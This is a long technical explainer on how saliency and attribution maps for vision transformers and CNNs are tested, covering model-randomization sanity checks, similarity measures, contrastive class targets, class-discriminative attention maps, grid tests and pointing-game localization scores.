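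The final map also leaves out the class information that the exact sum contains. Each term $a_i\,(w_c\cdot h_i)$ in the sum depends on the class $c$, but the map uses only the weights $a_i$ and the similarities, which are the same for every class. A radiologist who asks why the model chose meningioma over glioma would therefore get the same map for both tumours.

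## Testing maps by randomising the model

A map that only copies an image's brightness or edges doesn't need a trained model. Replacing all of a model's weights with random numbers should therefore leave such a map mostly unchanged, but it should change a map that reflects what the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this comparison, called the randomization test, in 2018, and papers on new attribution methods still report it.

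### From the output head down to the patches

The main version of the test destroys the model in steps:

1. Compute the map of the trained model for one image and one target.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random values of the kind used to start training, and compute the map again for the same image and target.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, recompute the map, and continue until no trained weights remain.
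4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

In ViT-B/16, the randomisation order would be the output head, layers 12 to 1, and finally the class token, position vectors and patch embedding. Stopping at layer 1 would leave the patch embedding's 768 learned filters intact, so the model would not be fully randomised.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained, and got similar results. In either version, if the model's head is random, its "goldfinch" logit is an arbitrary number, and the map shows what affects that number.

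### Measuring how much a map changed

Adebayo and colleagues used four measures of similarity, two of which are rank correlations. These rank the scores in each map from lowest to highest and correlate the two sets of ranks. The signed version ranks the scores as they are, and the absolute version drops the minus signs first. Suppose four patches score 4, −3, 2 and −1 before randomization and 4, 3, −2 and −1 after it. The absolute rank correlation is 1, because the sizes haven't changed, but the signed one is 0.2.

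The third measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows at the same position in maps $A$ and $B$ and averages the results:

$$\frac{k_1+2\,m_A m_B}{k_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\times\frac{k_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k_2+v_A+v_B}$$

Here $m$ is a window's mean score, $v$ its variance and $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ the covariance between the two windows. The small constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ prevent division by zero. The fourth measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). It divides each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels, makes a histogram of the directions in which the scores change within each cell, and correlates the histograms of the two maps.

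An edge pattern that survives randomization affects the HOG correlation most directly, keeping it high because HOG records little except the position and direction of edges. Reversed signs don't lower this correlation, because the usual version of HOG treats a step from dark to bright like a step from bright to dark. The absolute rank correlation also stays high, since the outline keeps its high scores. SSIM is less predictable because shared edges raise it, but reversed signs make its covariance term negative. The signed rank correlation can fall to zero even when a viewer still sees the same bird in the map.

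As a baseline, Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between gradient maps and random noise on 50 ImageNet images, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. This baseline is too low for patch-level maps. If software paints each patch as a flat 16-pixel square, 56% of all 5 by 5 pixel windows lie entirely inside one square. Both maps have zero variance in those windows, so the second factor of SSIM is exactly 1 whatever the patch scores are. The grid lines also add the same horizontal and vertical edges to both HOG histograms. It is safer to compare the 196 raw scores and to use the similarity between maps of two unrelated photographs as the baseline.

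### The results of 2018

Adebayo and colleagues ran the test on convolutional and fully connected networks, but not on transformers. They randomized Inception v3, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

Adebayo and colleagues added a second test that randomizes the labels instead of the weights. They trained one model on the correct labels and another on labels shuffled among the training images. The second model could only memorize its training set, where it reached more than 95% accuracy, and it did no better than guessing on new images. If both models give the same map for a new image, the map cannot explain how the image relates to its correct label. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses.

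| Method | After randomizing the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes, with more disconnected regions |
| Input times gradient, integrated gradients | Object stays visible, signs change | Input's shape stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still marks most of the digit |

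Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed when the weights were randomised. In a separate example, guided backpropagation maps of a hand X-ray were almost indistinguishable whether the network had been trained to estimate a child's age or had entirely random weights.

Whether integrated gradients and input times gradient pass the test depends on whether the user considers the signs of the attributions. On a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this resemblance to the original map, but the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The measures disagree because both methods multiply by the input, and randomising the model changes the gradient but not the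 pixel values.

Whether Grad-CAM passes the randomisation test also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of guided backpropagation. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth and often empty over large areas, where SSIM is high. Patch-level maps share both properties, so a high SSIM alone is weak evidence that a patch-level map has failed the test.

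Guided backpropagation and its variants, which were the least sensitive to the weights in the randomisation tests, also produced the maps most similar to an edge detector's output. Adebayo and colleagues then removed everything from a photograph except its edges and recomputed the maps. For guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, the new maps looked much like those of the full photograph, so these methods had used little besides the edges.

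### Random noise passes the test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) argues against using the test to rank attribution methods. Lower similarity after randomization can come from noise in the maps as well as from greater sensitivity to the model. The paper proves that, among pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. Maps from a random number generator meet this condition, though they contain no information about the model. The same holds for the rank correlations.

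Noise can also hide a pattern that doesn't depend on the weights. Suppose the maps from the trained and the random model each consist of the same silhouette plus independent noise with nine times the silhouette's variance. The correlation between the two maps is then $1/(1+9)=0.1$. The map seems to depend strongly on the weights, although its only pattern is the same for both models. Plain gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so some of their good results in this test may come from noise.

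Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with one that blurs the highest-scoring regions of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0). Guided backpropagation, which does poorly in the randomisation test, clearly beat plain gradients, input times gradient and integrated gradients in the blurring test. The two tests ranked the methods in nearly opposite orders. But blurring mainly removes edges and texture, which may favour a method that highlights edges, so this result does not show that guided backpropagation explains the model better.

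### What top-down randomization leaves intact

The other two objections concern the model. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers trained, so part of the model's behaviour remains, and an accurate map should reflect that.

The half-randomized model computes $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random layers above. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, neither does the output, whatever $g$ is. An accurate map must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization. Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the rest with five different seeds. In their LRP maps, a lake surface, skin and grass stayed unimportant with every seed, while the outlines of a fish and of fingers kept their scores.

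Strong activations tend to survive as well. Suppose a unit with random, normally distributed weights takes one input from each of the running example's patches, and the inputs from the 40 bird patches are at least ten times as large as those from the 156 sky patches. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when the bird's total contribution is positive, the probability that the sky's contribution exceeds it is at most

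$$\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{10}{\sqrt{156/40}}\right)\approx 0.06$$

The bird therefore usually dominates even though the unit has learned nothing.

Residual connections preserve more of the output. Binder and colleagues randomized one convolutional layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class logits still correlated with their old values. The LRP map also stayed largely the same. When they split the map by path, the part that passed through the residual connection was practically unchanged, while the weaker part that passed through the random weights changed considerably.

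Their experiments used only convolutional networks, but both effects should matter for vision transformers. ViT-B/16 has 24 residual connections, two in each layer. If a randomized layer adds to each token an update half as long as the token and at right angles to it, the cosine similarity between the token before and after the layer is 0.89. After four such layers, it is still 0.64. Since tokens also keep their positions, much of the spatial pattern that the trained layers produced can reach the top layer.

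Lower layers in a transformer seldom ignore a patch completely. But by the middle of many models, attention already favours the object, and the class token has collected information mainly from there. If only the head and the last few layers are random, the output is an arbitrary function of a class token that still describes mostly the bird. An accurate map of that output should then be brightest over the bird. (The theorem about strong activations carries over less well, because a transformer rescales each token before attention, which removes much of the difference in size.)

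Attention rollout shows the effect in numbers. In the earlier example with a class token, a bird patch and a sky patch, two trained layers gave the bird 0.43 and the sky 0.17. Small random weights make attention nearly uniform, so suppose the second layer now gives each token a third of its attention. The scores become

$$\text{bird: }\tfrac23(0.3)+\tfrac16(0.8)+\tfrac16(0.1)=0.35,\qquad \text{sky: }\tfrac23(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.1)+\tfrac16(0.8)=0.22$$

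After the top layer is randomized, the bird still has 62% of the patch score, down from 72%. If all the tokens in a 12-layer model have nearly the same rollout map by layer 11, randomizing layer 12 would barely change the result, because averaging nearly identical maps gives nearly the same map.

If a transformer's map changes little over the first few randomization steps, it may still accurately reflect the model, which is still partly trained. Full randomization avoids this problem because nothing learned remains. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects a map at all, but not as a way to rank two methods that both pass.

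### Recent results

Recent papers show that the choice of measure can reverse the conclusion. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) introduce SplitLRP, which rewrites a ReLU network as the difference between two networks without negative weights and applies LRP to the result. They tested it on VGG16, a convolutional network, by randomising only its last three fully connected layers. The table compares one version of SplitLRP with four older methods. Deconvolution is a predecessor of guided backpropagation.

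| Method on VGG16 | HOG correlation | Signed rank correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP, layer 7 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.471 |
| Deconvolution | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.481 |
| DeepLift | 0.365 | 0.274 | 0.716 |
| Input times gradient | 0.313 | 0.082 | 0.621 |
| Gradient | 0.188 | 0.416 | 0.353 |

The SplitLRP map hardly changed when measured by HOG and rank correlation, but it changed more than the DeepLift map did when measured by SSIM. The rank correlation of 1.000 means the order of the scores stayed practically the same, so the low SSIM must come from changes in their size. Someone who reported only SSIM would conclude that SplitLRP depends on the randomized layers much more than DeepLift does.

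VGG16's convolutional layers were still trained, so an unchanged map isn't necessarily a copy of the image's edges. It does show that the map is not specific to a class, because the randomized weights included those that distinguish classes. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the insensitivity to the rewritten network, whose non-negative weights make gradients explode and leave the last layers with little influence on the map. The maps from their other two methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, which rescale the backward pass, changed more.

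*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests LRP maps on a vision transformer after randomising all its weights. The paper describes LRP as a game in which two players choose routes backward through the network, one for evidence in favour of the output and one for evidence against it. With the default settings, the game produces an ordinary LRP map. On ViT-B/16, the map after randomisation had a rank correlation of 0.454 (ignoring signs) and a HOG correlation of 0.469 with the original map. This rank correlation was the highest of the methods compared on that model. On VGG-16, the corresponding correlations for another version of LRP were 0.341 and 0.457.

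These values are well below the value for an unchanged map but far from zero, which suggests that a considerable part of the pattern comes from the image and the architecture. One possible explanation is that, at the first layer, this LRP rule divides the score among pixels in proportion to each pixel's value times a weight, so the pixel values affect the map even when the weights are random.

*Playing the Network Backward* also compares the routes, using a distance that is 0 if two models distribute the score over the same routes in the same proportions and 1 if they have no route in common. The distance rose as soon as the first layer was randomised and levelled off near the value for fully random models. For individual images, it was almost unrelated to how similar the maps were, with rank correlations of at most 0.19. The backward calculation had therefore changed, but adding up the routes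 that end at each pixel hid much of that change. This doesn't help someone who sees only the heatmap, which keeps part of its pattern even without a trained model.

Cosine similarity, another common measure, can be misleading for patch maps whose scores are all positive. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, presents a two-layer vision transformer for medical images that computes class evidence for each of 196 patches. A softmax turns the evidence $e_i$ into a map:

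$$s_i=\frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_{j}\exp(e_j)}$$

Suppose the evidence in two maps is unrelated and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The maps' cosine similarity is still about $e^{-0.04}=0.96$, because both consist mostly of the same positive background level. Their rank correlation would be about zero, and their 20 highest-scoring patches would have only about two in common, the 10% overlap expected by chance. A map can therefore change entirely after randomising the model and still have a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original.

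The measures differ in the same way when a model barely changes. Angelakis converted trained qZACH-ViT models to 8-bit arithmetic and compared 3,600 pairs of maps. The cosine similarity was 0.99996 and the rank correlation 0.994, but the overlap among the top tenth of patches was 0.969. For a claim about a beak, which covers four patches, the overlap is the most relevant measure because it measures whether the same patches rank highest.

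### Survival, change and learned silhouettes

If a map keeps its pattern after full randomisation, the pattern comes from the image, the architecture or the attribution formula. The pattern cannot show that the trained model relies on a bird's beak, for example, because it appears without training. The map may still describe the random model correctly, as input times gradient does for a linear model with random weights. The test also does not show whether the surviving pattern follows edges or brightness. Comparing the map with an edge detector's output and with the image itself can help distinguish the two.

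A map that changes has passed a much weaker requirement. Attention rollout would pass on a typical vision transformer, since random weights make attention nearly uniform and the map nearly flat. Yet rollout gives the same map for every class. (In a heatmap, the usual rescaling to between 0 and 1 can hide even this change.)

Training can also teach a model to find objects. DINO's attention maps outline a bird well, although DINO never learned to identify goldfinches, and they lose this ability when its weights are randomised. In the running example, suppose the trained model's map is the perfect silhouette and the fully random model's map is noise. Their similarity is then close to zero, so the silhouette map passes the test as clearly as a map of the beak alone would.

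## Testing maps by changing the class explained

Changing the class explained can distinguish a map of the bird's learned silhouette from a map of its beak, which randomizing the model cannot do. With the photograph and model fixed, one compares the map for the bird's own species with the map for another class. A silhouette should stay in place, while evidence that separates the classes should move. Attention rollout always fails this test because its formula does not include the class.

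The choice of the other class determines what the test measures. Switching to a cat in the same photograph tests whether the map finds the right animal, while switching to a related bird species tests whether it finds the right part.

### Shared and class-specific scores

Let $s^A$ and $s^B$ be the maps for species A and species B. Their mean $m$ is the shared component, and half their difference $d$ is the class-specific one:

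$$m_i=\frac{s^A_i+s^B_i}{2},\qquad d_i=\frac{s^A_i-s^B_i}{2}$$

Adding $d$ to $m$ gives the map for A, and subtracting it gives the map for B. In the running example, suppose both maps are 1 on all 40 bird patches, except that the map for A is 2 on the four beak patches and the map for B is 2 on four wing patches. Then $m$ is 1.5 on those eight patches and 1 on the other 32, while $d$ is 0.5 on the beak, −0.5 on the wing and 0 elsewhere. The squares of $m$ sum to 50 and those of $d$ to 2, so the class-specific component accounts for 2/52, or about 4%, of the total.

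| Pair of maps | Correlation over 196 patches | Class-specific share |
|---|---|---|
| The same silhouette for both species | 1.00 | 0% |
| Silhouette plus beak, silhouette plus wing | 0.91 | 4% |
| Silhouette of a dog, silhouette of a cat next to it | −0.26 | 50% |

The beak and wing maps look almost identical by both measures, although they highlight completely different parts of the bird. Their correlation is high because both maps separate the bird from the sky. Over the 40 bird patches alone, the correlation is −0.11. The dog and cat maps (40 patches each) look far more class-specific but contain no information about parts. Comparing maps only inside the object is therefore a better way to test a claim about a part.

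Differences in scale can also look like class-specific evidence. If one map gives 1 to every bird patch and the other gives 3, the class-specific share is 20%, even though both maps show only where the bird is. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, found that gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, and they expect a dominant class's map to be about three to four times as strong as the others. Scaling both maps to the same sum of squares before splitting them removes this effect.

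*CASE* (2025) avoids the problem of scale by comparing only the top 5% of features (about ten patches on a 14 by 14 grid) in the maps for the two highest-scoring classes. It also tests whether the difference between the maps is statistically significant. On DenseNet, a convolutional network, nearly every method passed this test, including weak baselines. With enough images, even a tiny difference becomes significant, so the amount of overlap is more informative than the p-value.

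### One class score minus another

One can explain the difference between two class scores, $y_A-y_B$, called a contrastive target, instead of comparing two maps. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) phrases the question as "Why P, rather than Q?" *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) gives a reason to ask it. On a photograph of a zebra and an African elephant, ordinary LRP gave the same map for both classes, while a contrastive version marked only the animal whose class was being explained.

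There is also a mathematical reason to prefer differences. A classifier converts its logits into probabilities with a softmax, which depends only on the differences between them:

$$p_A=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{c\neq A}\exp(y_c-y_A)}$$

Adding the same quantity $g(x)$ to every logit doesn't change any prediction, but it adds the gradient of $g$ to every class's gradient. If $g$ measured how prominent the object is, every class's map could show a silhouette that no prediction depends on. Taking the gradient of $y_A-y_B$ removes this effect because $g$ cancels.

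*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu et al., 2025) applied this idea to Grad-CAM on a CLIP ViT-B/16 with a linear classifier. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, the ordinary maps for "blue grosbeak" and "grandala", another blue bird, were nearly identical and covered mainly the body. With the contrastive target, the map moved to the wings, whose colour distinguishes the two species. The method needs no photograph of a grandala because the classifier already has weights for that class.

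The region a map highlights depends on which classes are being contrasted. For an Andean siskin, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the yellow neck and chest. The contrastive maps highlighted the wing when the siskin was contrasted with a Patagonian sierra finch, the head with a canary, and the back with a bananaquit. A claim that the model relies on the head should therefore state which class the siskin was contrasted with.

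Zhang and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target class's probability fell than the most similar class's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this gap was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for the contrastive version. With DINOv2 as the image model, the gaps were 0.041 and 0.049. These gains are modest, and the measure favours methods that explain a difference between classes. By default, the method uses $y_A-0.6\,y_B$ and averages over three similar classes, so 40% of any common $g$ remains.

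The difference between two logits can be small even when there is strong evidence for both classes. In a photograph of a dog and a cat from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), ViT-B/16 gave "basenji" a logit of 8.14 and "Siamese cat" 7.59. Strong evidence for each animal could largely cancel, leaving the gap of 0.55.

### When subtracting two maps works

For some methods, one can compute the two maps separately and subtract them. Signed gradients, input times gradient, and integrated gradients with a fixed reference image are all linear in the target:

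$$S(y_A-y_B)=S(y_A)-S(y_B)=2d$$

A ReLU or an absolute value breaks this equality. The table shows three patches with their raw scores for each class.

| Raw score for A | Raw score for B | ReLU, then subtract | Subtract, then ReLU | Absolute value, then subtract | Subtract, then absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

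The patch in the middle row counts against both classes, but less against A, so it favours A over B. Applying the ReLU to each map before subtracting deletes that evidence. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished Grad-CAM maps produced noisy pictures, while the contrastive target gave clean ones. Rescaling each map to 0–1 first causes a similar error.

Gradient-weighted attention is not linear in the target, even without its ReLU, because it multiplies matrices across layers and each matrix contains a gradient. With two layers, doubling the target quadruples the product of the two gradients. The gradients therefore have to be taken of $y_A-y_B$ directly, since subtracting the map for B from the map for A would generally give a different result.

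Swapping the classes in a contrastive map from a linear method changes the target from $y_A-y_B$ to $y_B-y_A$, which flips the sign of every score. The two maps therefore have a correlation of −1 for any model, so passing the class-swap test is not evidence of the map's quality. Contrastive LRP maps likewise always differ between classes but are not necessarily meaningful for every class, according to the 2018 work on the method.

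Another approach removes the shared pattern after computing the maps. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution in Multimodal Large Language Models*, explain individual words that a model generates about an image. They build a context map $c$ from the maps of the preceding words, find the multiple of $c$ that best fits the current word's map, subtract it and drop the negative scores:

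$$s'=\max(0,\;s-\beta c),\qquad \beta=\frac{s\cdot c}{c\cdot c}$$

In the running example, with the map for B as $c$, $\beta$ is $48/52=0.92$. The beak patches keep a score of 1.08, the wing patches drop to 0, and the rest of the bird keeps 0.08. The beak's share of the total rises from 18% to 64%. But the subtraction removes any pattern common to the two maps, including real evidence for both classes, so the result no longer explains A's score on its own.

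### One class against all the others

Eriksson and colleagues reproduced a 2022 proposal by Yipei Wang and Xiaoqian Wang, which subtracts a weighted average of the maps for all other classes. The weights $\alpha_s$ are the softmax probabilities with the target class left out. For gradients, this amounts to explaining the probability $p_A$ instead of the logit:

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x}=p_A(1-p_A)\Big[\frac{\partial y_A}{\partial x}-\sum_{s\neq A}\alpha_s\frac{\partial y_s}{\partial x}\Big]$$

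The factor in front is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 99%. A confident prediction therefore gives a very faint map, and the usual rescaling hides this.

On a VGG-16 trained to recognise bird species, the researchers selected images whose second most likely species had a probability above 10%. When only the top two species were counted, the second had an average probability of 29%. Blurring everything except the regions that Grad-CAM marked as evidence for that species raised this to 46%, while using the contrastive map instead raised it to 76%. The contrastive map separated the evidence for two competing species much better. When no second species came close in probability, the two kinds of map performed almost equally well for the top species.

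The results for vision transformers are less clear. On a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on photographs of food, most Grad-CAM maps seemed unrelated to the image. Gradient-weighted rollout did better. In one photograph, it marked rice for one class and noodles for another, and the contrastive version showed more detail. Eriksson and colleagues present these as examples and give no measurements for the transformer.

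### Class-discriminative attention maps

Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, add the class to an attention map. Their method, CDAM, applies input times gradient to the tokens $T_i$ that enter the last attention layer:

$$s_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

In the simplified model with one head and fixed attention weights, this equals $a_i(w_c\cdot v_i)$, the attention weight times the value's effect on the class score. In the earlier example, the beak received 10% of the attention but accounted for the whole difference between two species. With that difference as the target, CDAM would give the beak 100% of the total score. In a real model, the beak's token can also carry information from other patches, so a high score for that token is limited evidence that the beak itself mattered.

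Brocki and colleagues tested class discrimination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs containing objects of two classes. The model was a small DINO transformer with a linear classifier. They blurred pixels in order of score, once from the highest and once from the lowest, while tracking the logit of one class. The area between the two curves measures how well the map orders the pixels for that class. They then repeated the test with the map for the other class.

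| Method | Area, right class's map | Area, wrong class's map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth CDAM | 827 | 4 | 823 |
| CDAM | 632 | −107 | 739 |
| Grad-CAM | 643 | −38 | 681 |
| Integrated gradients | 574 | 34 | 540 |
| Input times gradient | 439 | 6 | 433 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 643 | 350 | 293 |
| Partial LRP | 348 | 345 | 3 |
| Attention map | 393 | 393 | 0 |

(The published tables give the right-class area and the difference, and the middle column follows by subtraction. Smooth CDAM averages CDAM over noisy copies of the tokens.)

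Gradient-weighted attention kept more than half of its score when tested with the wrong class's map, so a pattern common to both classes accounted for much of its success. Partial LRP, which traces relevance through only part of the network, lost almost none of its score. CDAM's negative area means that the wrong map tended to rank pixels in reverse order, because evidence for one object often counts against the other.

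Comparing maps by eye can mislead. In the table, integrated gradients and input times gradient were more class-specific than gradient-weighted attention across the whole test. Yet on a photograph of a burger and a hot dog, their maps did not seem to change with the class, while those from gradient-weighted attention shifted somewhat. This may be because the signed pixel scores of the first two methods can change order without changing the overall shape a viewer sees.

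### BiCAM

Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, extend the idea to several layers. For each head, their method BiCAM multiplies the class token's attention to a patch by the effect of that patch's value vector on the class score. It then adds up the results over heads and over the last eight of ViT-B/16's 12 layers:

$$s_i=\sum_{l,h}\alpha^{(l,h)}_i\left(v^{(l,h)}_i\cdot\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial o^{(l,h)}}\right)$$

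Here $o$ is the head's output at the class token, and $\alpha$ is a softened version of the attention weight. BiCAM keeps negative scores. On a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" was positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and its map for "zebra" had the opposite signs. BiCAM and CDAM are both linear in the target, so with either method one can subtract one class's map from another's directly.

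Su and Luo compared the positive scores with the outlines of the target objects and the negative scores with the outlines of the other objects. On PASCAL VOC, the positive map's overlap with the target was 0.370, compared with 0.356 for AGCAM, an earlier method that combines attention with gradients, and 0.069 for rollout. The negative map's overlap with the other objects was 0.259. On COCO, which has more varied scenes, the overlap was 0.297 for the positive map and 0.114 for the negative map. The examples with clear sign reversals therefore separate the objects more cleanly than the average result does, especially for negative scores.

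BiCAM's results also depend heavily on how much it softens attention. It divides the attention scores by 2 before the softmax. Without this softening, the overlap on VOC fell from 0.370 to 0.105. Dividing by 3 lowered the overlap to 0.206 but improved the patch-removal score from 0.463 to 0.490, so the setting that best outlines the object is not the one that best predicts the effect of removing patches.

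### Image grids

Photographs with two labelled objects are not always available. The grid test, mentioned earlier for DAVE, uses mosaics of single images instead. If $s$ is the map for the class in cell $k$ of an $n$ by $n$ grid, the cell's score is

$$L_k=\frac{\sum_{i\in k}\max(0,s_i)}{\sum_{i}\max(0,s_i)}$$

A uniform map scores $1/n^2$ on an $n \times n$ grid. This is 25% for the two-by-two grids in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* (2023) and 11% for the three-by-three grids in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). Scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the grids are the same size.

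Wróbel and colleagues also report results for LeGrad and AttnLRP on their two-by-two grids and their box test, which measures the score inside the object's bounding box.

| Model | LeGrad, grid | LeGrad, box | AttnLRP, grid | AttnLRP, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 47.7% | 80.1% | 58.4% | 60.8% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 42.6% | 77.8% | 54.6% | 68.2% |
| DeiT-III-B/16 | 34.6% | 77.5% | 53.8% | 77.7% |
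| DINO ViT-B/16 | 29.0% | 82.3% | 37.5% | 76.0% |

LeGrad had both its best box result and its worst grid result on DINO. It put 82% of its score inside the object's box but only 29% in the correct quarter of the grid, close to the 25% of a uniform map. Global saliency would produce this pattern.

An attribution map can score low on the grid test and still be accurate. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, give the example of a grid with two dogs of different breeds. Features of one dog raised the class score of the other, so a map that marked both was not necessarily wrong. To rule this out, they built a version of the test in which each image passes through the network separately and has its own output head. Only one image can then affect the score being explained, so any attribution outside that image's cell is wrong.

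They also put images of the same class in two opposite corners. On two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, Grad-CAM marked both images, although only one could affect the output, because it uses one set of feature weights for the whole input. Its usual form for vision transformers does the same, so it could also highlight a second beak that the prediction does not depend on. Methods based on gradients at the input avoided this error because the output's gradient with respect to the disconnected image is zero.

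Rao and colleagues point out that neither version of the test can be used to evaluate a map within a cell. For vision transformers, the grid also makes the parts of each image smaller. *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers* shrinks its grids from 448 to 224 pixels because the models expect a fixed input size. In such a grid, the bird in the running example covers about ten patches instead of 40, and its beak covers about one.

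### Related classes and synthetic birds

Attribution maps for dogs and cats can pass every test so far by highlighting only each animal's silhouette. Two related bird species make a harder test because their silhouettes are nearly the same, so only differences within the silhouette can distinguish them. With real photographs, though, nobody knows in advance which parts of the bird the model uses to tell the species apart.

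Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, avoid this problem with computer-generated birds. Each of their 50 species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. For each image, they choose two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird shown. For example, one might have its beak and tail, and the other its wings and feet. The map for the first species should then give more attribution to the beak and tail than the map for the second does, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. The test includes only images where removing these parts affects the two class scores as expected.

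This test compares the same parts across two maps, so a silhouette that both maps share does not affect the result. The beak and wing maps of the running example would pass both comparisons, despite their correlation of 0.91. Two silhouettes that differ only in strength would pass only one. But the test ignores the size of the difference, so a tiny shift in the right direction counts as much as a large one.

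Hesse and colleagues applied the test to 24 combinations of models and methods, including several on ViT-B/16. Taking absolute values of integrated gradients made the maps less class-specific, which fits the arithmetic above. Rollout cannot distinguish classes but still did well on the combined score, which averages this test with others. A good combined score therefore does not show that a map is class-specific. The test's birds are much simpler than real ones, so a method that passes may still fail on photographs of two similar species.

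### When similar maps are correct

Two classes can give similar maps because the model uses the same evidence for both, such as plumage all over the body. In that case, accurate maps for the two classes in the running example would be similar on most patches. The model can also use evidence in unexpected places. When Brocki and colleagues used CDAM to explain the concept "zebra" in a photograph containing an elephant, it highlighted wrinkles on the elephant's trunk, possibly because the model responds to them as it does to stripes.

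When two similar classes get similar maps, explaining an unrelated class can help show whether the two classes share evidence or the method ignores the class. Plumage may support both "goldfinch" and "siskin", but it should not support "teapot". If the "teapot" map has the same positive scores over the bird, shared plumage evidence is an unlikely explanation, and either the method may be ignoring the class or the model may be adding the same quantity to every logit. Repeating the test with the goldfinch logit minus the teapot logit as the target removes that quantity. The comparison should use raw scores, not rescaled ones.

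Editing the image can test the class-specific component directly. Suppose the scores in the running example are contributions to the logits. Each map sums to 44, so species A and B are tied. Replacing the beak with one typical of neither species should remove the extra 4 points from A and leave B unchanged, so the logit difference $y_A-y_B$ should fall from 0 to about −4. If the difference hardly changes, the model was not using the beak to distinguish the two species, even though the maps differ there.

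## Scoring maps against boxes, outlines and parts

A localization score measures how well a map agrees with a region that someone has marked by hand, such as a bird or its beak. Computing the score doesn't require a second model or class, but its meaning depends on which region was marked and on what an uninformative map would score.

### Two pointing games

The pointing game uses only the highest-scoring pixel. The map gets a hit if that pixel lies in the reference region, and its score is the share of images with a hit. The energy-based pointing game, which served as the box test for DAVE, uses the whole map. For nonnegative scores $s_i$ and a reference region $G$, it computes

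$$E(G)=\frac{\sum_{i\in G}s_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A random point falls in the region with probability equal to the region's share of the image, and a uniform map has the same share of its total score there. That share is therefore the baseline for both games.

Rescaling a map can change its score in the energy version. Suppose a map gives 2 to each of the running example's 40 bird patches and 1 to each of the 156 sky patches. The bird holds 80 of the 236 points, or 34%. The usual rescaling subtracts the lowest score from every patch, which leaves 1 on each bird patch and 0 on each sky patch and raises the bird's share to 100%.

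### The August 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues used the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare their 13 methods on eight models: ResNet-50 (a convolutional network), ViT-B/16 and six newer designs, including Swin. They took the absolute values of every map, rescaled them to 0–1, and scored the maps with the pointing game, using the object's bounding box. They also scored six of the methods with the energy-based pointing game, using the object's exact silhouette.

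| Map | ViT-B/16, box | ViT-B/16, silhouette | Swin-B, box | Swin-B, silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Input times gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

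(SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes its variance. Grad-CAM++ weights locations by higher-order derivatives.)

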